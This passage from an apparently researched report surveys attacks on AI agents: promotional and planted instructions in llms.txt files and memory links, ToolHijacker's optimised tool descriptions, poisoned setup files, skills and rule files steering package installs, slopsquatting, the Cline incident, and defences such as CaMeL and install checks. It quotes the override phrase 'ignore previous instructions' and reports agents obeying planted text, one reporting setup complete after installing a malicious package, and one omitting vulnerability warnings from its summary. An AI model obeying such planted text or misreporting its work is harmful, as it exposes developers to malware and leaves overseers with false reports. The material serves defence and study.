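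None of the four tests is enough alone. Legitimate set-up guides contain commands. Visibility is weak protection, because few developers will open llms.txt while an agent is working. Vendors can legitimately write about competitors, as Clerk does on a public page comparing its login service with seven others. Persistence is often useful, since developers want an agent to remember how their project works.

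Promotion becomes manipulation when a vendor both commands the agent on a question the user has left open, such as which vendor to choose, and puts the command where the user is unlikely to look. It is worse if the instruction persists, because the user may have forgotten where it came from. By this standard, Stripe's block is documentation, because someone who asks an agent to add Stripe presumably wants it to follow Stripe's instructions, though they may disagree about Billing. The memory links are manipulation, because a person who asks for a summary hasn't agreed to change the assistant's future advice.

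The line against PayPal would fall between the two. The same text would be harmless to a developer who had already chosen Stripe but manipulative towards one still comparing vendors, so nobody can classify such a line without knowing what the user asked for.

### Why text for machines is hard to police

If a company puts a false claim on its home page, customers and competitors may complain, but far fewer people will see a claim that only machines read. About 70% of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

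A company may not know what its own llms.txt file contains. In June 2026, webhosting.today (2026) found these files on the websites of 110 companies in the hosting industry. SEO plugins had written 28 of them. One file was 727 kilobytes long, so an added sentence would be very hard to notice. None of the companies had signed its file, so an agent couldn't use a signature to check whether anyone had altered it. An intruder or a compromised plugin could add a false support number or a recommendation for a malicious program. The publication found no case of this and acknowledges doubts about whether AI systems read the files at all. Signatures wouldn't stop promotion that the company wrote itself.

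A website can show agents a different page from the one people see. webhosting.today describes an October 2025 test in which the security company SPLX sent invented content only to AI crawlers, and the AI systems repeated it as fact. A customer who checked the page in an ordinary browser would not see the invented content.

Automated searches for prompt injections pick up harmless text and miss polite instructions. When Google scanned saved web pages, most of the matches were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. The remaining instructions included pranks, search optimisation and "helpful guidance" as well as attacks, according to SecurityWeek. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which do not appear in Stripe's block or in the memory prompts that Microsoft published.

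Still, anyone can inspect a public file, so researchers can look for promotional instructions on a large scale, as Common Crawl did with llms.txt files. They can't do the same for assistants' memories, which are in private accounts. Microsoft counted the prompts in links, not what assistants had saved.

### Rules and penalties

Google prohibits some of this promotion in its spam policies. It bans attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, hiding text from visitors to manipulate search engines, and showing search engines a different page from the one people see. Sites that break these rules can rank lower or disappear from the results. Google clarified in May 2026 that its existing policies cover AI answers, but added no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policies do not name any company penalised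 for manipulating AI answers.

The rule covers only Google Search. A "Summarize with AI" link targets a person's own assistant, so the rule probably doesn't apply to it. Removing a vendor from Google's results also has no effect on an agent that opens the vendor's website directly or uses another search engine.

Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot, but it doesn't name the 31 companies or report any penalty for them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the finding in a public database of AI incidents, but a listing carries no penalty. The machine-written summary in the OECD's entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, wrongly gives the number of companies as over 50, which is apparently the number of prompts. Neither Google's policies nor Microsoft's study addresses whether laws against misleading advertising cover text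 that only a machine reads.

Penalties could also hurt the wrong company. Paeng warns that a vendor could plant a command to recommend a competitor's product, expecting models to recommend that product less. Opus put the Edifier earbuds in its top two in 8% of trials when one of the four Edifier documents contained the command, and in 28% when Paeng replaced that document with a review of another brand. The other three Edifier documents were the same in both cases. No Claude model refused to answer, so a user would have seen only an ordinary list of other brands. If models ignored the planted command but judged the rest of the evidence normally, the vendor would gain nothing from planting it.

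## Attacks that redirect tool calls and package installs

A vendor that plants promotional text usually wants a sale, but an attacker may want to run code on the developer's computer or steal the company's data. A coding agent gives the attacker two good opportunities, because it calls tools, some of which belong to strangers, and installs packages. It has usually done both before anyone looks at the finished login page.

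### Hijacking the choice of tool

An agent may have access to thousands of tools, too many to describe in its context. Many systems therefore choose a tool in two steps. In the retrieval step, a program called a retriever turns the user's request and every tool description into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then returns the k descriptions whose numbers are closest to the request's. In the selection step, the language model reads those descriptions and picks a tool.

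*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolHijacker, an attack on both steps. The attacker publishes a single tool with a description optimised for one job, such as checking the weather, so that agents will choose it however users phrase the request. With an email tool, a successful attacker could read every message the agent sends through it.

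The attacker has to know which job to target and have somewhere to publish the tool. They don't need to see the other tools, know which retriever or model the agent uses, or send the agent any test requests. They practise on a stand-in for the real system, with their own requests, tool descriptions, retriever and model. Their objective is to find the description d<sub>t</sub> that wins most often in this practice system:

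$$\max_{d_t}\ \frac{1}{m'}\sum_{i=1}^{m'}\mathbb{I}\Big(E'\big(q_i,\ \text{Top-}k'(q_i;\,D'\cup\{d_t\})\big)=o_t\Big)$$

Here q<sub>1</sub> to q<sub>m′</sub> are the practice requests, and D′ is the set of practice tool descriptions, to which the attacker adds d<sub>t</sub>. Top-k′ is the retrieval step, which returns k′ descriptions, and E′ is the practice model that chooses among them. The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 if the model's answer is o<sub>t</sub>, the attacker's tool, and 0 otherwise. The expression is the share of practice requests for which the model picks the attacker's tool. If it does so for four of five requests, the score is 0.8.

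Shi and colleagues used only five practice requests per job. They then added the malicious tool to two real libraries, one with 199 tools and one with 9,650, and tested seven jobs in each library, with 100 phrasings per job. The table shows how often each model chose the malicious tool under the version of the attack that needs no access to any model's inner workings.

| Model | Library of 199 tools | Library of 9,650 tools |
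|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.1% | 77.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.1% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.4% | 92.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.4% | 79.6% |

The attack needs both halves of the tool's description. The first half resembles users' requests, so the retriever selects it, and the second half gets the model to choose the tool. In one test on GPT-4o, a description with only the first half always reached the model, but the model chose the tool just 5% of the time. With only the second half, the model chose it 63% of the time, and most of the failures happened because the retriever left it out. With both halves, the model chose it 99% of the time. Simple hand-written commands worked at most 32% of the time on GPT-4o, because the retriever rarely selects text that has little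 to do with the request.

These results are a poor guide to the risk in late 2026 because all eight models date from 2024 or earlier. The test also told the model to choose exactly one tool and output only its name, so it couldn't reason about the options or refuse. A company can block the attack at the start by allowing only tools it has checked, although Shi and colleagues note that the provider of an MCP tool can change the tool's description after approval.

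### Altered setup files

A malicious package can run code during installation, whereas a malicious tool runs only when the agent calls it. The attacker has to get the agent to install the wrong package, and an obvious way to do this is through the instructions that come with a project.

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) asked coding agents to read the files of ordinary-looking Python projects, install the dependencies and check that the projects worked. Most of the attacks were changes to setup files, such as the README (the page that introduces a project) or the list of packages to install. An outsider could propose such a change to a popular project, and Bagmar and Saraf say that projects often accept documentation-only changes automatically.

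The study covered 12 scenarios and nine combinations of a model and an agent program (the software around the model, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or GitHub's Copilot CLI). An agent passed if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. A warning afterwards counted as a failure, because by then a malicious package could already have run its code.

Agents caught crude misspellings, such as "tranformers" for the popular package transformers, in 268 of 270 runs. They did worse when the wrong name looked like a reasonable alternative, such as "azurecore" for azure-core, and much worse when the name was right but the package came from an untrusted source. The table shows how often each combination caught four of the problems.

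| Agent program and model | Plausible wrong name | Untrusted source on the same computer | Untrusted source at a public address | Untrusted source inside the package list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
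| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 29 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 mini | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 2 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

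An agent could reasonably trust a package source on the same computer, because developers sometimes keep a local copy of a registry. Bagmar and Saraf dropped this scenario from a later test for that reason. The same reasoning does not apply to an unknown public address.

No combination of model and coding agent refused to install a package version with a publicly known vulnerability in 270 runs. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installing the package in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. That warning is still useful because a vulnerable package does no harm until someone exploits it, which gives the developer time to upgrade.

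Bagmar and Saraf repeated some scenarios on npm and on Cargo, Rust's package manager, with three of the combinations. Only Opus 4.8 refused an untrusted source before installing, and it did so only on npm when the source had a public address.

The study didn't test human developers, who also install the wrong packages. For example, an outdated package called sklearn gets about 1.7 million downloads a month from people who want scikit-learn.

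### Why agents catch bad names and miss bad sources

A misspelled package name conflicts with the model's training data, where the correct name appears in a huge number of tutorials and programs, so the model tends to return to the correct one. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that the training data also includes many security warnings about misspelled packages, though they didn't test this explanation.

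An unfamiliar download source doesn't contradict anything the model knows. Many companies run private registries for their own packages, and adding one is routine. Bagmar and Saraf found the setting for it in more than 5,500 README files on GitHub. No model can know the address of every company's registry, and an agent that refused all unfamiliar ones would fail at a lot of legitimate work. The package's name can also be correct, so the model has no error in it to fix.

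To recognise a malicious source, the agent has to inspect what the source supplies. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 downloaded the package without installing it, read the code, found that it collected access keys and sent them elsewhere, and refused to continue. In a failed run, Sonnet 4.6 installed the same package without inspecting it and reported that the setup was complete.

In the last column of the table, the changed source was one line in the list of packages, so an agent could notice it only by reading the list. Sometimes the agent passed the whole file to the installer without reading it and never saw the change.

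Agents are also more likely to follow instructions in some kinds of text than in others. In another scenario, a program's error message told the agent to install a package, and all nine combinations refused every time, but many of the same agents followed a similar request in a README. They seem to treat instructions in a project's files as coming from the developer, even though an outsider may have edited them.

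When a user casually asked Sonnet 4.6 for a security review after the installation, it identified the malicious package in all ten runs, so it had the knowledge to catch the package earlier.

### Malicious skills and rule files

Skills and rule files give an attacker many more chances than a setup file does, because they can affect every session that loads them, while a setup file matters mainly when someone sets up the project. Developers often download skills and rule files from strangers.

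*Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "dependency steering" for using a skill to push a particular package. The researchers took harmless skills, added text that looked like a company's security policy, and had a program improve the text until models favoured a package the researchers had chosen. In the main test, the text was meant to make models use a package called awesome_request where they would normally use requests, a very common Python package for web requests. The researchers then gave the models ordinary programming jobs and counted how often the chosen package appeared in their code or installation commands.

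| Model | Jobs written by a language model | Questions from Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 94% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 90% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 39% |
| Phi-4-mini | 35% | 21% |

The models tended to correct misspellings, which gave them some protection. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B never used "requets" when a skill plainly told it to, although it followed the same kind of instruction for awesome_request 61% of the time. But the optimised text got the misspelled name into 74% of the answers. An attacker who can plant enough of this text can therefore overcome the resistance that agents showed to crude misspellings in setup files.

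Liu and colleagues present the attack as hard to notice, but their success rates come from a setting where attacks were scored only on success, regardless of how suspicious the text looked. The attack never succeeded when they removed the package's name from the skill or disguised it heavily, though milder disguises still worked. A developer who looks up every unfamiliar package name in a skill would have a fair chance of spotting the attack.

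The five models were open and fairly small, and the researchers didn't test any commercial coding agents. They also measured only what the models wrote, not whether anyone would have installed the package.

*Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) filled both gaps. The researchers built harmless imitations of ten real packages, put them on a private copy of PyPI, and added text to rule files telling agents to use the imitations. Each imitation worked like the original but also printed a message, which showed when an agent's code had run it. The researchers turned off the steps in which a person confirms the agent's actions.

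Five open models running in OpenHands, an open-source agent program, imported the imitation in 79% of tasks on average. In 68% of tasks, the code also ran successfully and triggered the hidden message. With one set of hand-written instructions, the rates were only 15% and 11%, so most of the effect came from optimising the text.

Text optimised on one open model also worked on commercial agents. Cursor imported the imitation in 69% to 98% of tasks, depending on the package and the model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, importing it in 31% to 59% of tasks.

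With the same agent program, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Wang and colleagues think this is because they follow rule files more faithfully, which is what developers normally want. More popular packages were harder to replace, probably because models have a stronger prior for them.

The researchers examined all 87 of Claude Code's tasks for NumPy, a package for numerical work. The attack succeeded in 27. In 22 of those, the agent mentioned the planted rule and followed it, and in three it recognised the text as an attack but obeyed anyway. It refused out of suspicion in 16 tasks and ignored the rule without comment in 11.

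In another 33 tasks, Claude Code tried to use the imitation and went back to NumPy only because it got an error saying the package wasn't installed. Including the 27 successes, the agent first tried to use the wrong package in 60 of 87 tasks, or 69%.

The attack was much weaker in existing projects, where the planted text is a much smaller part of what the model reads. When agents had to reorganise code across several files of a real project, they used the imitation in 19% of 43 tasks. Most professional work takes place in existing projects, so the 79% figure probably overstates the risk there, though it may be more accurate for new projects.

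### One model in different agent programs

A company can't judge its exposure from the model alone. Bagmar and Saraf gave Opus 4.8 the same project in two agent programs. In Claude Code, it caught the untrusted source on the same computer in 10 of 10 runs, but in a larger test with Copilot CLI, it caught it in 9 of 30.

The order reversed for another attack, so neither program is safer against every attack. Sonnet 4.6 caught the source at a public address in all ten runs with Copilot CLI and in none with Claude Code.

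Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to act on its doubts. They attribute the second to security advice in Copilot CLI's system prompt, which seems to make models suspicious of unknown public addresses. Both explanations are plausible. The experiment shows that the program matters, but it can't show which part is responsible, because switching programs changes the system prompt, the tools and the order of work all at once.

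The order in which an agent works can also affect whether it catches a wrong package name. In two scenarios with plausible wrong names, Sonnet 4.6 caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI. Claude Code tended to run the README's installation command as written, while Copilot CLI first rewrote the project's list of packages, which made the model spell out each name.

The rule-file study found similar differences with a weaker model. Qwen3-Coder 30B imported the imitation of the data-analysis package Pandas in 50% of tasks when it ran in the agent program Aider and 96% when it ran in Pi Coding Agent. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in the programs' system prompts and in how they arrange the text the model reads.

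These differences also affect how long a test result stays valid. Agent programs get frequent updates, and a change to a system prompt could remove a protection the company relied on, even if the model stays the same.

### Packages that do not exist

Package hallucination is a mistake by the model itself, so unlike all the attacks above, it doesn't need an attacker's text to reach the agent. The model names a package that sounds right but doesn't exist, and the installation normally fails.

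An attacker can find package names that models often invent and register malicious packages under them. Neither PyPI nor npm reviews a new developer's first upload. The next time a model invents one of those names, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often this mistake happens. Five models each answered about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions in April 2026, and Churilov checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November.

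| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4 mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other, partly because it gave no usable code for 32% of the questions. Those answers contain no packages, so they lower only the second figure.

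An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found that the rate averaged 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best commercial models have hardly improved since then, but DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in Churilov's test, has caught up with them. Smaller open models may still do much worse.

Models often invent the same package names. All five had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package published under one of those names could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests this happens because tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and every model learns that name from the same pages.

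Attackers don't yet seem to be exploiting this on a large scale. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%) within roughly six months. One of those packages contained known malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers who wanted to keep the names away from criminals. However, the models suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

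The list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, but these names were no more likely to be registered than the other invented names, which had stayed private. The groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect, so this is weak evidence that publishing such lists is safe.

If 3% of answers contain an invented package name and someone has recently registered 1% of those names, roughly three answers in 10,000 name a recently registered package, which may or may not be malicious. An attacker who registered the names that models invent most often would achieve a higher rate.

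The rate may be lower for coding agents because they can search the registry or read an error message and correct themselves, while the models Churilov tested answered from memory. In a small check by Bagmar and Saraf, agents had to set up a project that used Celery, a well-known Python package, without documentation that named it, and all seven models found the right name every time. But checking only that a package exists doesn't protect an agent once an attacker has registered the name.

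Models also recommend skills that nobody has written, and they often repeat the same invented names, according to *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026). In one of its experiments, an attacker who registered the 500 most common names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations.

Models often get the owner of a code repository wrong. When a developer asks an agent to download a project by name without saying whose it is, the agent has to work out the full address. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models invented the owner for 92% of recently popular GitHub projects. Some of the resulting addresses were available for anyone to register, and coding assistants tried to download from them. These projects were new, so the models had probably seen little or nothing about them in training, and the figure would presumably be much lower for older, well-known projects.

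### Demonstrations and harm to real users

Most of the evidence comes from researchers who attacked their own systems. *Skills That Don't Exist* describes a test in which researchers published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code tended to invent, and Claude Code then recommended it in an isolated test. The repository attack has had wider press coverage. Cawley (2026), in *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked*, reports that the attack could work on nine popular AI platforms, which does not mean that criminals had used it.

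A similar demonstration involved ClawHub, a public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, showed how easily someone could attack OpenClaw's users through the registry. The report gives no figures and mentions no victims. The demonstration is evidence of a weakness in how the registry handled skills, but not of how often people download malicious ones.

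Another group of researchers found 120 domains whose llms.txt files referred to names nobody had registered, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. A company's own documentation was therefore sending agents to names anyone could claim. The researchers registered one such package name, and a coding agent at a Fortune 500 company contacted their server within an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026).

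This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because the agent was doing its normal work. It also shows that an llms.txt file can be dangerous even if it is rarely read, because a coding agent that reads it may install what it finds there.

The clearest case of harm to real users involved Cline, a coding assistant. Its developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, which anyone could submit. On January 28, 2026, an attacker submitted a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then used several other security holes to get malicious code into an official update, as Krebs on Security reports, citing the security firm grith.ai. Thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full system access and that their owners hadn't asked for.

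Krebs on Security doesn't report that the attacker stole anything with that access. The attack still harmed the owners of thousands of computers, who had to find and remove a powerful agent installed without their permission. It began with prompt injection, but it would have failed if Cline's developers had closed the other security holes.

In this case, the attacker tricked the vendor's agent, and the malicious code reached the victims through a normal update. The victims' own agents hadn't made a bad choice, and reviewing Cline carefully before buying it would not have made a manager any less exposed.

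Attackers also harm many users without tricking any AI agent. In 2026, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. Those versions had more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours, according to Bagmar and Saraf. The package's name and source were correct, so an agent that checked only those would have installed the malicious version.

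## Defences, and what each leaves open

Every defence against these attacks leaves a gap, which depends on where the defence acts. Some defences change the model or screen the text it reads. Others restrict the program around the model, how the agent compares products, or what the agent may do without a person involved.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. StruQ puts the user's instructions and the outside text in separate parts of the input and trains the model to obey only the user's instructions. SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe answers to injected text over unsafe ones. According to Shi and colleagues, SecAlign cut the success of earlier injection attacks to nearly zero. But their attack on tool selection, ToolHijacker, succeeded 87% to 97% of the time against SecAlign and 93% to 99.7% against StruQ.

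Both methods date from 2024, and newer models generally resist ordinary injections better. But training a model to ignore stray commands still doesn't help much against ToolHijacker, because its tool descriptions contain no command that looks out of place. Like honest descriptions, they explain what a tool does and when to use it.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which SecAlign did not stop attacks that try to make an agent reveal a secret. SecAlign's training covers text instructions, not agents that call tools, so the test shows only that the protection didn't carry over to a new setting.

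### Detectors and scanners

A detector screens text for signs of an attack. In known-answer detection, the detector puts a test instruction in front of the suspect text, telling the model to repeat a phrase such as "Hello World!" and ignore what follows. If the phrase is missing from the model's answer, the suspect text has probably overridden the test instruction. When Shi and colleagues added seven malicious tool descriptions to each of two tool libraries, this method missed all of them.

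Perplexity detection flags text that a language model predicts poorly, because automated attacks often produce strange strings of words. Shi and colleagues set the threshold to flag only about 1% of harmless descriptions. The detector missed every malicious description that a language model had written in fluent sentences. A version that examines a few words at a time caught one of the seven in the smaller library and none in the larger one.

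Companies also sell scanners for skills. Liu and colleagues tested eight on skills that steer agents towards a chosen package. Of the three that look for known patterns, two found nothing and one reported a low risk. One of the four that use language models caught the skills. So did SandyClaw, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and records what it does.

Liu and colleagues then gave the two successful scanners' findings to the program that writes the malicious skill, and had it write a new version. One scanner no longer reported any problem, and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious". The new skill got the chosen package into 66% of the answers, down from 90%, but an attacker would probably accept that. The researchers tried this with only one model and one package. Attackers can easily revise their skills in the same way, since some of these scanners are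 free and anyone can test a skill on them before publishing it. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, also warns that defences which stop a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers adapt.

Detectors can still be worth having. Anthropic's detectors blocked many attempts by Shade, an automated attacker, but Shade succeeded at least once in most scenarios. Detectors help most against attackers who reuse old text and least against false claims.

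### Warnings and checks before installation

A company can tell its agents to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf gave Codex increasingly specific warnings about package sources before it set up a project with an untrusted source in its package list. Codex caught the source in none of 15 runs without a warning and in 93% with the most specific one. The improvement is probably smaller than this suggests, because the same three models had caught the source without a warning in 9 of 30 runs in the main test.

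The warnings had no effect on a different problem, a package version with a known vulnerability. Codex installed the vulnerable version every time. When Bagmar and Saraf specifically told Sonnet 4.6 to check versions, it refused the vulnerable one in all ten runs, up from two. A warning seems to help only with the problem it names, so a company has to think of each attack in advance.

An ordinary program can make the same checks every time. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that pauses Claude Code before it installs a Python package. The program checks that the package exists, how old it is, and how its name compares with those of popular packages. It also looks for untrusted sources, including ones hidden in the package list or a settings file, and searches a public database of vulnerabilities. If any check fails, the program blocks the installation.

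This program caught 10 of the 11 attacks Bagmar and Saraf tried. It missed the error message that told agents to install a package, because the package was real. All the agents rejected that instruction on their own, but none refused to install a vulnerable version of a package, so the program and the models each stopped an attack the other missed. The name and source checks raised false alarms for only five of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages.

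However, Bagmar and Saraf built the program for these attacks and didn't test it against anyone trying to get around it. It reads only the installation command, so it misses packages installed in other ways, such as by a command that updates the whole project. It would probably also have allowed the malicious versions of LiteLLM until someone reported them to the database.

The timing of a check also matters. The npm installer automatically checks for known vulnerabilities, but only after it has installed the packages. Opus 4.8 passed these warnings on to the user in 20 of 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in only one, so a developer who relied on GPT-5.5's summary would almost never have learned of them.

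### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, assumes that hostile text may fool any model that reads it, so it limits what that model can do instead of relying on a model to recognise the attack. It consists of two language models and an ordinary program called the interpreter (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

The privileged model reads the manager's request but never reads web pages or other outside text. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. For the login service, the plan might contain these steps:

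1. Fetch the pricing page of each vendor on the company's list.
2. From each page, extract the monthly price as a number, and whether the service supports passkeys (sign-in without a password) as a yes or no.
3. Drop the vendors with a "no" and pick the cheapest of the rest.
4. Open an account with that vendor.

The interpreter carries out the plan, and only the interpreter can call tools. For the second step, it gives each page to the quarantined model, which can return only a price and a yes or no. If a page contains an instruction to send the company's access keys to a certain address, the instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model can still return only those two values. The privileged model never reads the instruction, and no step in the plan sends keys anywhere.

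An attacker can still try to change the values the plan uses. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a plan that finds Bob's email address in a set of messages and then writes to him. A hostile message could supply a different address, and the plan would send the message meant for Bob to the attacker. CaMeL labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and the labels carry over to anything computed from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the company's rules and allows or blocks the call.

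CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, can check some rules against the whole plan before any of it runs. One of its rules covers payments:

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\big)$$

A value is "tainted" if it comes from untrusted text, and **AG** means "at every point on every path through the plan". In words, whenever the agent sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text.

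This rule would suit an agent that pays known bills, but a buying agent has to get the price from the vendor, so the rule would block nearly every purchase. A company could relax it by accepting any price up to $50 from vendors on an approved list. That would stop payments to unapproved recipients, but an approved vendor could still charge $49 for something worth $20.

In tests, separation works very well against injected commands. In *The Framing Gap*, a design like CaMeL stopped all 210 attempts to steal a secret, using the same small model that had failed with other defences. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested teams of agents with five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it.

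The remaining 0.2% understates a weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues found in how agents pass work to each other. They asked a team of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. In the applicant database, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent fetched the data and the second summarised it, without changing their plans. The second agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed the data.

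A company would have the same problem if one agent researched login services and passed its findings to another that buys them. Peters-Gill and colleagues send instructions and data separately, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data. This cut the attack success rate to 0.0%. It also made the agents somewhat less useful, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

### What separation leaves open

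CaMeL makes its plan before reading any outside text, so it is hard to use when that text contains the steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental limitation of such designs. For example, the agent can't know which commands connect the login service until it reads the vendor's set-up guide. The privileged model could plan from memory, but its memory may be out of date, as it was for the team with the old SharePoint command. Letting it read the guide would bring back the risk of prompt injection.

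Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use graphical interfaces, where the planner has to anticipate what might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four for simpler text-based tasks. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction. Some small open models did better with a plan than without one.

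They also found an attack, which they call branch steering, that works without changing the plan. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement so that the agent clicks it and lands on the attacker's website. Every action is in the plan, but false information determines which branch the agent follows.

A vendor can steer a purchase in the same way. If its page falsely claims that its product costs $5 and supports passkeys, the quarantined model returns those values, and the interpreter picks that vendor as planned. CaMeL can block actions the manager didn't authorise, but the manager authorised every step here, so CaMeL doesn't prevent a choice based on false claims.

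FIDES, a similar system, has an optional exception that illustrates this limit. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that the exception lets through untrusted values that can take only a few forms, such as a yes or no or one item from a fixed list, because an attacker can do little with them. The developers of FIDES left it off in their own tests. The exception is sensible for many tasks, but when an agent picks one vendor out of eight, the vendor's name is such a value, so the exception could let an attacker decide the purchase.

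*CARI* also mentions Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, and IsolateGPT, which runs untrusted extensions separately. Both limit what an agent can do, but a company still needs another way to protect the agent's choices.

### Approved lists, registries and pinned versions

People can compare vendors in advance and restrict the agent to an approved list. No web page can then make the agent buy from a vendor that isn't on the list. The agent may still favour one approved vendor for a bad reason, but at worst it buys a service the company has already judged acceptable. The drawbacks are that the company has to keep the list up to date, and new vendors have to persuade a person before any agent can consider them.

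For packages, the equivalent is a list of trusted sources. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that agents install from PyPI, with a warning about known vulnerabilities, and from private registries the company has set up. They say an agent should ask before using an unknown source and refuse any source without an encrypted connection. When they wrote this in July 2026, no agent or package manager did it by default.

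A trusted source such as PyPI can still contain bad packages, since anyone can publish there. A stricter company can run its own registry and include only packages it has reviewed. Reviewing them takes a lot of work. According to research that Bagmar and Saraf cite, installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

Pinning tells the installer to use one exact version of a package. A project that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have picked up the malicious ones. A team can also record a hash of the package's contents, so that the installer rejects an altered file. But a pinned version stays in place after someone discovers a security hole in it, so pinned versions need regular checks for vulnerabilities. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for pinned versions with known vulnerabilities. Their rough counts were 155,000 cases for 20 Python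 packages and 519,000 for 20 npm packages.

### Comparing products on checked facts

An agent is harder to sway with praise if it gives praise no weight. Alibaba's *IndustryLLM* (2026), a report on buying industrial parts such as pumps, proposes a method that would also suit software. The agent divides the buyer's request into hard requirements and preferences, then marks each hard requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown for every product. Missing information, an expired certificate and a supplier's unverified claim all count as unknown. The agent keeps only the products that satisfy every hard requirement and ranks them by preference.

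Suppose the manager needs a login service that supports passkeys, costs at most $50 a month and stores customer data in the European Union. One vendor advertises its service as the only one suitable for customer data. That claim matches none of the three requirements, so it doesn't affect the choice. Another vendor promises European storage on its sales page, but no contract or audit confirms it. The agent marks that requirement as unknown and looks for evidence, asks the manager or leaves the vendor out.

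Nobody has shown that the whole method works. Alibaba tested how well its model turns requests into structured requirements, but not whether the complete process picks suitable products. The method also depends on what counts as evidence. A company that accepts a vendor's own questionnaire is still trusting the vendor. Small new vendors may lose out because they can't yet afford an audit. Praise can still affect the ranking if the manager's preferences include something vague, such as "easy to use".

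### Filtering, then choosing at random

Sometimes several products meet every requirement, and the agent chooses among them by habit. To counter this bias, Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model, Qwen3-14B, read the request and the list of candidates and return every API that can do the job. A program then picks one of those at random, with equal probability.

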